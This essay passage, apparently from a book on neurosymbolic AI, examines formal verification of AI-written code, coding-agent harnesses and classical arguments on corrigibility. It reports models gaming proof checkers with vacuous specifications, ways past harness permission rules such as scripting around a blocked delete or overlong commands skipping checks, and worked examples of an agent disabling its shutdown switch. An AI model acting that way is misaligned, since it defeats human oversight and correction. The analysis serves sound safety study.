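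Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to capture a whole language model, because the model's training text is so varied. They find it more plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular jobs, such as copying a sequence that appeared earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy verification, but they take this as a reason to replace the models with code.

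Tegmark answers the objection by conjecturing that more intelligent systems can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. Humans are the best example, since no other species can write down a law of gravity. The results from small transformers also support the conjecture a little, because the networks that coped with longer inputs were the ones that yielded short programs. But those networks were trained on tasks that short programs can solve, and even humans have made hardly any progress in writing down how they see. A more intelligent system might turn more knowledge into code, but it would probably also know more things that have no short description, so the share could rise or fall.

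Despite this objection, engineers could still replace part of a system. They might extract the rule that decides whether a door should open and leave face recognition to a network. The rule's decisions would then be only as reliable as the network's answers, as with the bank's misread payslip.

Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a model might need to be about as intelligent as a human before it could convert everything it has learned into code, since only humans can put much of their knowledge into symbols. They note that some researchers think it would be too late to control such a system by then. Having a separate system read the model's weights could avoid this problem. MIPS did not need human-level intelligence to do this, but it worked on networks with at most 81 hidden numbers. For much larger networks, Tegmark and Omohundro hope that powerful AI systems will do the extraction. People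 would then depend on one powerful system they can't read to make another readable, unless they can check the resulting code without trusting the system that wrote it.

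## What does a proof about AI-written code guarantee?

People can accept code from a system they don't trust if it comes with a proof that a machine can check. In *formal verification*, such a proof establishes that the program meets its specification on every possible input. The proof is only as useful as the specification, and even for a simple task it is easy to write a specification that doesn't capture what the program is meant to do.

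### Specifying a sort

Suppose the bank wants a program that sorts a list of debts from smallest to largest. A first specification might require only that the output is in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever position i comes before position j.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no items out of order. The bank could add that the output must contain the same items as the input. But if that means only that every value in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose a debt. The second requirement has to count:

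for every value v, v appears as many times in the output as in the input.

These two lines determine the output completely, so anyone who understands them can predict what the program will return without reading its code.

Testing can't cover every list, since there are 10^20 possible lists of just ten whole numbers between 0 and 99. A proof covers them all with an *invariant*, a statement that stays true while the program runs. Suppose the program takes the debts one at a time and inserts each into a new list, just before the first larger debt. The invariant is that the new list is in order, and that the new list and the remaining debts together contain exactly the original items. This is true at the start, when the new list is empty, and each insertion keeps it true. When no debts remain, the new list is in order and contains exactly the original items, as the specification requires. The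 checker confirms each step by fixed rules of logic, as Lean does for a theorem.

The proof guarantees only what the specification states. A program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one also meets both requirements. But 20 different debts have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so the program could take 77 years at a billion orders a second. The guarantee also depends on the computer working correctly and on the compiler correctly turning the code into machine instructions.

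### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

The computer scientist George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis that programs should carry their own proofs, an idea known as *proof-carrying code*. Suppose a phone runs a stranger's program only if the program never reads other programs' memory. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys this rule. The phone checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't need to know who wrote either one. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the phone rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the rule.

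Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this to code from powerful AI systems, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows enormously with their length, and very few of them prove any given statement. But the time needed to check a candidate proof is roughly proportional to its length, and a working checker for mathematical proofs can be written in only 300 lines of Python. An AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, while people decide on the specification and control the checker. In the full plan, special hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof.

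Until recently, people had to write these proofs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program can use. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that its proof had taken about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. Writing the code itself had taken only about two person-years. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, or roughly two lines per day of work, and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of low-level code were correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand, and uses an ordinary programming agent to write them without supervision.

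### Vericoding

In *vericoding*, a language model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

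| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 18% | 27% |

The rates for Lean leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, which the team reported separately. Dafny did best partly because it proves many steps automatically and uses whole numbers of unlimited size, while proofs in Verus must also account for numbers that grow too large for the memory that stores them. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

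Models from 2026 can handle larger jobs. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a system that wrote and verified Heapsort, a fast sorting method that is much harder to verify than inserting items one by one. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, tested agents on 43 whole software projects, rewritten in Lean, with 2,705 specifications between them. The agents had 90 minutes for each project and had to write both the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5 finished 27 projects at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8. Ten projects were too hard for every agent, even when the researchers supplied the code. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications, but any unproved one could leave a bug undetected, so Ye and colleagues counted only finished projects. In a few cases the agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. This made the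 proof easier and didn't lower their score, because the specifications didn't cover speed.

AI agents have also written complete verified programs. Lean's chief architect, De Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything, so other proofs and zlib's own tests have to rule that out.

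*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) then describes how Claude attacked this program over a weekend. More than 105 million runs on deliberately awkward inputs revealed no memory errors in the program's own code, but Claude found one in the Lean runtime, the unverified code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Claude also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the data size stated in the file was enormous. No theorem covered the code that read this size.

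Some tasks come with a ready-made specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook on verification into Lean and proved the translations correct. The company estimates that the proofs would have taken people two and a half years of work. Nobody had to define "correct" for each statement, because the translation only had to match the original. An engineer could update old software in the same way, but software proved to match the original would also keep any bugs it had.

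### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Language models sometimes get a checker to accept their code without proving what they were asked to prove. Bursuc and colleagues had to block models from making the checker assume what they were supposed to prove, and from replacing a specification with one that any program meets. An untrusted AI can therefore write the program and the proof, but it must not be able to change the specification.

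Honest mistakes are harder to block. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful results and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Even careful human review misses some errors. Ye and colleagues had reviewed every specification by hand, but agents still found several faults in the benchmark, some by proving that no program could meet a specification.

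The problem can be much worse when a language model also decides what to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used other researchers' published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs from ordinary descriptions. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of those included no requirement on the output. Dafny had checked, for instance, that each of these programs would finish, but not that its answer was right.

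Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that forces every program to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed tests that the system hadn't been given. The researchers illustrate the danger with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is at least 0, a program that always returns 0 will pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Some failures may have had causes other than a weak specification, such as faulty tests. Specifications from experts are probably better, but so far the errors are common enough that a "verified" label means little to someone who hasn't read the specification.

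### Is proof the only path to controllable AI?

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) Part of their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation that fits the axioms must violate it. They add that computers have finitely many states, and that a powerful hostile AI may well find the violation. They conclude that people need systems with safety proofs, and need to see the proofs, because an adversary can fake other kinds of evidence.

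For a finite machine, the first step holds even without Gödel's theorem. Someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach and check that each is safe, and that list would be a proof. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, and there may be no proof shorter than the full list. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system has a flaw. Even if it has one, the attacker still has to search for it, and the theorem doesn't establish how long either search will take. The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that without a proof people can't be sure there is no flaw, and they should worry more if the attacker is much better at searching than they are.

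The theorem also covers only situations that the axioms describe. For example, a proof based on axioms about a chip's instructions would not rule out an attack that overheats the chip until it makes errors.

A guaranteed limit is also only one part of control. The specification for sorting fixes the whole output, so people can also predict the program's behaviour. They can predict much less from a proof that an AI-written program never opens a particular door. If that program fails in some other way, they may have to search through code that nobody has read. Elsewhere in the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro make the narrower, more defensible claim that only their path *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI.

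### From code to the world

A proof that a program sorts lists correctly only has to consider the program's input and output. To prove that a program does no harm, someone also has to supply a world model that describes how each output affects people and the physical world, and the proof holds only if that model is accurate. For example, Mobileye's following distance depends on an assumed rate of braking. That assumption may be false on an icy road, so cars can collide even though the mathematics is correct.

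Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines that make DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The proof would need a model of what any DNA sequence might do in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

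Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, objects more generally that people would still have to be convinced that a world model matches reality. He would rather study the possible dangers directly. His criticism was also aimed at guaranteed safe AI, a proposal that makes the world model an explicit part of the system. He adds that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro can largely accept this point, because they want to replace the weights with code. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

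A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the machine in the laboratory follows that design. Someone would have to inspect its parts, and again whenever anyone might have altered them. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among their research problems and want sensors that detect tampering, hardware that is easier to inspect, and limits on the error when a mathematical model stands in for a physical object. In reply to critics, Omohundro has argued that engineers don't need to verify every existing system, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. This is a good answer for locks and computer chips, but it doesn't help with proofs about DNA, because nobody can redesign the human body to make them easier.

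### Starting with login security

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with narrower targets than a proof that AI will never harm anyone, such as securing cryptocurrencies and private messages, or guaranteeing that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In *Provably Safe AI*, an undated talk, Tegmark says that his group and a foundation are verifying the messaging app Signal. Proofs for these targets need little or no model of biology, and they would be valuable even if the larger plan failed.

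They still need complete specifications, though. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote verified security software, including code for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to another computer. One agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The checker accepted every proof because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The first stage of the connection worked, but the first encrypted message failed in an ordinary test with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program. A mistake that weakened the encryption without breaking the connection would have been much harder to notice.

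Even a perfect login system will admit a chatbot that has tricked an employee into revealing a password, and the login program will still have met its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail. They therefore want secure hardware at the most dangerous facilities to enforce precise conditions for each action, so that less depends on the judgement of a few people. If one of those conditions is an authorised person's approval, the hardware can check that the approval came from that person, but not whether someone tricked them into giving it.

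## Do language models that write code and plans bring design back?

Most code that language models write comes without a proof of correctness, but people can read it, unlike a network's weights. How much they learn from it depends on what the code does. A language model may write a program that does the whole job, propose a plan for other software to check, or choose every step itself while hand-written software carries them out.

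### When the model writes the program

Suppose a bank customer asks, "I owe $2,400. Each month I pay off $150 and add $30 of new purchases. When will I owe less than $1,000?" A program-aided language model doesn't work out the answer itself. It might write this Python program, which the computer then runs:

```
debt = 2400
months = 0
while debt >= 1000:
    debt = debt - 150 + 30
    months = months + 1
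print(months)
```

The program prints 12. A reader can compare its four amounts with those in the question, and can also see that it leaves out interest. If the bank charges 1% a month, the answer should be 14, and an engineer can correct the program by changing one line. The reader can also see that the program would never stop if the customer's purchases were larger than her payments, because the debt would never fall.

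*PAL* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, explains that language models often broke a problem into the right steps but then got the arithmetic wrong. By writing programs, the model Codex beat PaLM-540B, a much larger model that reasoned in words, by 15 percentage points on a set of maths word problems. Models have become much better at arithmetic since then, so having a program that people can read may now matter more than the gain in accuracy.

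But this program answers only one question. Reading it doesn't show whether the model will include interest in the next program it writes, and a bank that answers 10,000 questions a day would have 10,000 programs to read.

*Code as Policies* (2022), from Google's robotics researchers, applies the idea to robots. People give the language model some example commands, each followed by suitable code, and the model writes code for a new command. The code calls some functions that report what the robot's cameras have detected and others that move the robot. For "put the red block in the nearest bowl", the code might measure the distance to each bowl, choose the nearest and call a function that moves the block there. If the code uses a function that doesn't exist yet, such as one for finding the nearest bowl, the model writes that too.

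Before the robot moves, an engineer can check in the code whether "nearest" means nearest to the block or to the robot. The engineer can also put a speed limit inside the movement function, and it will apply to every program that uses that function to move the robot. But even correct code will move the wrong block if the detector mistakes orange for red.

Reading the code is more worthwhile if people keep the program and use it many times. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) looks for such programs. People write a program that scores solutions and leave one function for a language model to fill in. The computer runs and scores each version, then gives the model some of the best so far, and the model writes another. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid without any three in a line. The largest set known before had 496 points, and FunSearch found a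 program that builds one with 512. In a related problem, mathematicians noticed a symmetry in the code and used it to improve the search.

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor, can rewrite whole files. One of its programs, a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred this rule to a network trained by reward partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. Like the CORELS rule list, it is readable even though nobody wrote it by hand. The scoring program can leave out something that users care about, just as a specification can.

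### When other software checks the plan

A plan can be easier to check than a program, because it may be just a list of actions. In Blocks World, a standard test of planning, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block A is on block B, block C is on the table, and the goal is to put B on C. A language model proposes picking up B and placing it on C. A checker tracks the position of every block and applies a human-written rule that the hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on it. It reports that A is in the way. The model then proposes moving A to the table first. Every action is now legal and the final position matches the goal, so the checker accepts the plan.

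Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues call this arrangement *LLM-Modulo*. The table compares models' results with a checker to the approximate scores the group had reported for the same models without one. The results with a checker come from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), except those for o1-preview, which come from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

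| Task | Model | Alone | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | GPT-4 | 35% | 82% |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | GPT-4 | 14% | 70% |
| Blocks World with disguised names | GPT-4 | 4% | 10% |
| Blocks World, plans of 20 or more steps | o1-preview | 24% | 98% |

Some of the gain comes from more attempts. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds of feedback on the ordinary Blocks World problems. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, it would have solved nearly all of them, so it must have kept failing on the same hard ones. For o1-preview, seven independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, would have solved about 85% of the problems. The model reached 98% within seven rounds, so the feedback probably helped as well.

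The disguised version is the same puzzle with unrelated words for the actions and objects. An ordinary planning program would do equally well on both versions, but GPT-4 solved very few of the disguised problems even with the checker's help. The checker still rejected every wrong plan, so its guarantee held, but most of the time the user got no plan. These are old models, and current ones can probably plan much better on their own, but a higher score wouldn't guarantee that any particular plan is correct.

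Most real planning problems are only partly checkable. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) turns the requirements for a trip into separate checks and gives a language model up to ten rounds to satisfy them all. An early version of this system did about six times as well as the baselines. A program can check exactly whether the trip fits the traveller's budget. It can also check that the plan includes different attractions, but not whether the traveller will enjoy them.

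### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

In a coding agent, the language model chooses each action after receiving the result of the last one. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can run commands and edit files on a user's computer. The ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, runs the model's tool calls, stores its memory and sets its permissions.

Marcus claimed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 vindicated him. He pointed to print.ts, a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points (places where the program chooses between paths). He called it the "kernel" of Claude Code and classical symbolic AI, though he also called the symbolic code a mess. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

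*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London, describes the core differently, as a simple loop that calls the model, runs the tools it requests and repeats. According to Greyling's *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, the harness gathers the instructions and the conversation so far, sends them to the model, and reads any tool requests in the reply. It checks each request against the permissions, runs the approved ones and adds the results to the conversation. The loop ends when the model replies with text alone. Greyling places this loop in query.ts, so print.ts is probably not the kernel.

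The study became known for a different number, from its companion page, VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, which classifies only 1.6% of about 512,000 lines of code as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as infrastructure. According to Greyling, the study took these percentages from a community estimate. Semafor quoted them without mentioning that source and added that the model is "sort of cordoned off from anything important".

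The percentages count lines of code and leave out the model's weights, so they don't measure how much the model decides. If the bank built a website with 100,000 lines of code around its loan network, the network's 701 numbers would be a tiny part of the system but would still determine every loan decision. In Claude Code, the model chooses which files to change and what to write in them.

Critics of Marcus's claim reply that ordinary software around a model isn't symbolic reasoning. One commenter on Marcus's post noted that developers were already using simple text matching to catch objectionable output from GPT-3. A loose enough definition would count a chatbot as neurosymbolic just because code checks the user's password. Mättas and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires symbols to take part in the reasoning itself. Greyling reports that the harness has no explicit planner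 or decision tree. The critics seem right about the loop and the permission rules. Marcus has a better case when the model runs a compiler or a calculation and uses the result to decide what to do next.

### One model, two scores

Marcus didn't test his claim that the harness makes Claude Code better. Testing it would require keeping the model the same and changing the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, provides such a comparison for a different model. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

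ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

These best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the settings explain little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none". Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

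So the software around a model can make a large difference to its results. But the improvement came from better memory, not from hand-written knowledge of the games or a symbolic planner, so it doesn't support Marcus's explanation. The change also made the system harder to inspect, because ARC Prize can see the notes in the Standard harness but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

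Those notes look like a designed system. Astra wrote down positions, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols, and a program that compared predictions with what happened. Together, these programs are close to the explicit world model Marcus has asked for, although a neural network wrote them. If a prediction fails, a reader can look for the rule that was wrong.

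### More code than anyone can read

Readable code gives people control only if they read it or test it well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* (proposed sets of code changes) that each engineer completed. Ten months later the company had nearly reached this goal and was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

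The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated reviewers checked 84%, up from about 19%. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Reassuringly, the company didn't have to undo or repair changes more often than before, but those figures include only the faults that someone noticed, and they don't show whether any engineer still understood the code.

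Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappears in results weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

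*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much more extreme case. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript, and its code was prone to memory errors that the programming language Rust can prevent. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year. The new version added more than a million lines, and at its fastest Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours to read a million lines, which is more than a year of full-time work.

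Sumner read samples of the output and relied on other checks for the rest. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, each comparing a result with the expected one. The suite didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so it could test the new version directly. The Rust compiler rejected many kinds of memory error. Two more copies of Claude, which saw only the changes and were told to look for faults, reviewed every line. One found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same piece of memory twice.

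These checks are much better than trusting the first draft. However, the tests cover only the inputs someone thought of, and copies of one model may miss the same mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product. Bun was also an unusually suitable project, because the old program already defined what the new one should do.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. That is practical at this scale, but it shifts the engineer's work from the program to managing the model that writes it. An engineer who corrects a line of Rust can know exactly what has changed, whereas a new instruction may affect thousands of lines, and the engineer has to rerun the tests to find out how.

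### What a harness can forbid

Claude Code runs on Bun, so once it uses the Rust version of Bun, the software that restricts Claude will depend on code that Claude wrote and reviewed. The restrictions themselves are much easier to read than that code. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, even a more specific one. If a user denies every command that deletes files and separately allows deletions in a temporary folder, the harness still blocks deletions in that folder. The user can predict this without knowing anything about the model, and can change it by editing one rule.

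Users can also write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, but the harness only passes these to the model as text, which the model may not follow. Early in the Bun project, several copies of Claude disrupted one another's work by running commands that temporarily removed or discarded changes. Sumner had Claude add an instruction not to use those commands, and the work went on. A permission rule could have blocked the commands even if a copy had not followed the instruction.

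Some of the permission system is harder to predict. Claude Code can ask the user before it acts, but Anthropic found that users approve 93% of these requests, so many probably click through without much thought. In automatic mode, Claude Code uses another language model call to judge whether an action is safe, so part of the safeguard is also learned. VILA-Lab also reports that commands with more than 50 parts skip the security analysis, because analysing them would freeze the program. The code for this exception is readable, but few users would think to look for it.

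How well a limit works also depends on where the harness applies it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that Claude Code relies on several layers of review, while OpenAI's Codex relies more on the computer's operating system. If a rule blocks only the usual command for deleting files, the model can still delete a file by writing a Python script. An operating system that denies the agent access to the file will block both the command and the script. A harness limits only what its rules cover, and in 2026 agents reached outside systems several times despite coded restrictions.

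## Would an agent with a hand-written goal still be hard to control?

A harness restricts what a coding agent can do, but training still determines what the model inside it tries to achieve. Engineers could write the goal themselves instead, though that alone wouldn't make the agent safe. Most of the classical arguments about uncontrollable AI predate modern language models and concern agents with explicit goals.

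In these arguments, an *agent* is a program that chooses actions by estimating how well they will serve a goal. Suppose engineers build a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital. They write its *utility function*, a formula that gives every outcome a number, and a search program that compares plans. For each plan, the program multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the plan's *expected utility*. The robot carries out the plan with the highest expected utility. Its design involves no training, and anyone can read the formula.

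### A goal that leaves something out

Suppose the utility of a delivery is 20 minus the number of minutes it takes. The robot can go through a corridor where patients practise walking, which takes 4 minutes and scores 16, or use the service lift, which takes 7 minutes and scores 13. The formula doesn't include patients' safety, so the robot takes the corridor even if it expects to knock someone over. A better search program could do more harm by finding more plans that the engineers never thought to rule out, such as jamming the lift doors open so that the lift is always waiting.

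Many of the best-known examples of this problem come from trained agents, but people wrote the faulty rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but earned more reward the fewer dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top when it let go, so it turned the red brick upright and dropped it. A hand-written search program with the same rewards could also have earned high reward with these tricks.

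A written goal does make the mistake easier to repair. After an accident, the hospital's engineers can subtract 1,000 points for hitting a patient. If the chance of a collision in the corridor is 1%, the corridor's score falls from 16 to 6, and the robot takes the lift. The engineers can also calculate that the robot will use the corridor only when it estimates the chance of a collision to be below 0.3%. But they can't tell from reading the formula what else they have forgotten. The driving reward that led a network to sit through green lights was also short and readable.

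Engineers might cover the remaining gaps with more penalties, for example for deceiving staff. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object that such an agent still has a reason to mislead people whenever a false belief of theirs would raise its score. The penalty only makes it search for ways of influencing them that the formula doesn't count as deception. They think engineers shouldn't build a program that searches for ways to harm them, even if they expect the search to fail.

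### Why most goals favour staying switched on

In 2023 Omohundro and Tegmark proposed running AI as verified code, but Omohundro had argued much earlier that the way an AI system is built doesn't remove the main dangers. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, unless engineers explicitly counteract these tendencies. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Omohundro says this holds whether the robot is built from neural networks or theorem provers.

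*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, even agents that don't value survival for its own sake.

Even a modest goal can have this effect. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still have miscounted. If success is worth 1 point and another check raises its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, the check is worth 0.009 points. If the agent loses no points for checking and has no better way to gain points, it will keep gathering resources for more checks. Engineers who can read the goal could subtract 0.01 points for each check, and the agent would stop. They would then have to make sure that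 the penalty also covers checks it gets other machines to do.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and always follows the best possible policy. Suppose there are four states where the agent could stay forever, and one of them is being shut down. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so in the other 18 an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid being shut down.

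The theorems extend this counting to much larger environments. If the environment has certain symmetries, then for any set of rewards, staying on is optimal under at least half of the ways of shuffling them among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the proportion to at least three-quarters for the small environment that Turner and colleagues used as an example. It also extends the result beyond optimal agents to many kinds of decision-making that engineers can direct at different goals, including some that involve learning.

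Counting shuffled rewards is a questionable way to predict what a real agent will do, since designers don't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting, going to Dreamland is now the better choice under most rewards. If one objects that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states was already a poor guide to what an agent would do.

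This dispute hardly matters for the hospital robot, because the engineers wrote one formula and can work out directly whether it favours staying on. It usually will, because a robot that is off delivers nothing.

Thorstad's other objection is more relevant. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So even if agents will find power useful, it doesn't follow that they will seize it however much that harms humanity. That seems right, but it depends on the agent having other values that hold it back, and a hand-written agent has only the values its engineers remembered to include.

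### Can engineers pay an agent to accept shutdown?

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to the robot, and there is a 20% chance that staff will switch it off first. The robot loses 1 point for disabling the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the switch, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. The robot therefore disables the switch, although nobody trained it to and its formula has no term for survival.

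Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it. It must not resist shutdown or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it builds should be corrigible too. One approach is to compensate the agent for being shut down. The table shows the robot's expected utility for different amounts of compensation, assuming no penalty for pressing its own switch.

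| Payment on shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 9 | 12 |

A reward of 8 points for being shut down is enough only because the robot would lose a fairly large number of points by disabling the switch. If it found a way to disable the switch that lost it only 0.1 points, it would do so, because it would end up with 9.9. With a reward of 12, the robot does best by shutting itself down at once. If it can't reach the switch, it might do something harmful so that staff press it.

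*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this last problem is less serious than it looks, and proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down. A system that escaped its restrictions would then switch itself off, which would warn people what it was capable of. Whether this is safer depends partly on whether the system can press the shutdown button more easily than it can manipulate people into pressing it.

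A reward of 10 avoids both problems, because the robot gets 10 whether or not someone shuts it down. Suppose the wire to the switch starts to corrode, and repairing it would lower the robot's score by 0.1. The robot gets 9.9 if it repairs the wire, but 10 if it lets the wire break, because nobody can then switch it off before it finishes the task. The reward removes the robot's reason to resist shutdown, but also its reason to keep the switch working. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on this approach, lists preserving the switch as a separate requirement.

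A fixed bonus also becomes wrong when circumstances change. If the robot takes on a second task worth 10, finishing both is worth 20, so a bonus of 10 is again too low. Soares and colleagues therefore studied a formula that recalculates the bonus for each action, so that the agent always expects the same utility with and without shutdown. They proved that the agent still wouldn't give up any utility, however little, to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. For example, if it wrote software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it wouldn't spend a moment making the machines stop when someone pressed the button.

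The recalculated reward for shutdown can also give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. The reward equals the score the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the reward for shutdown would be 10. The agent would now expect 10 points either way, so it would build the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. In a more complicated situation, the agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

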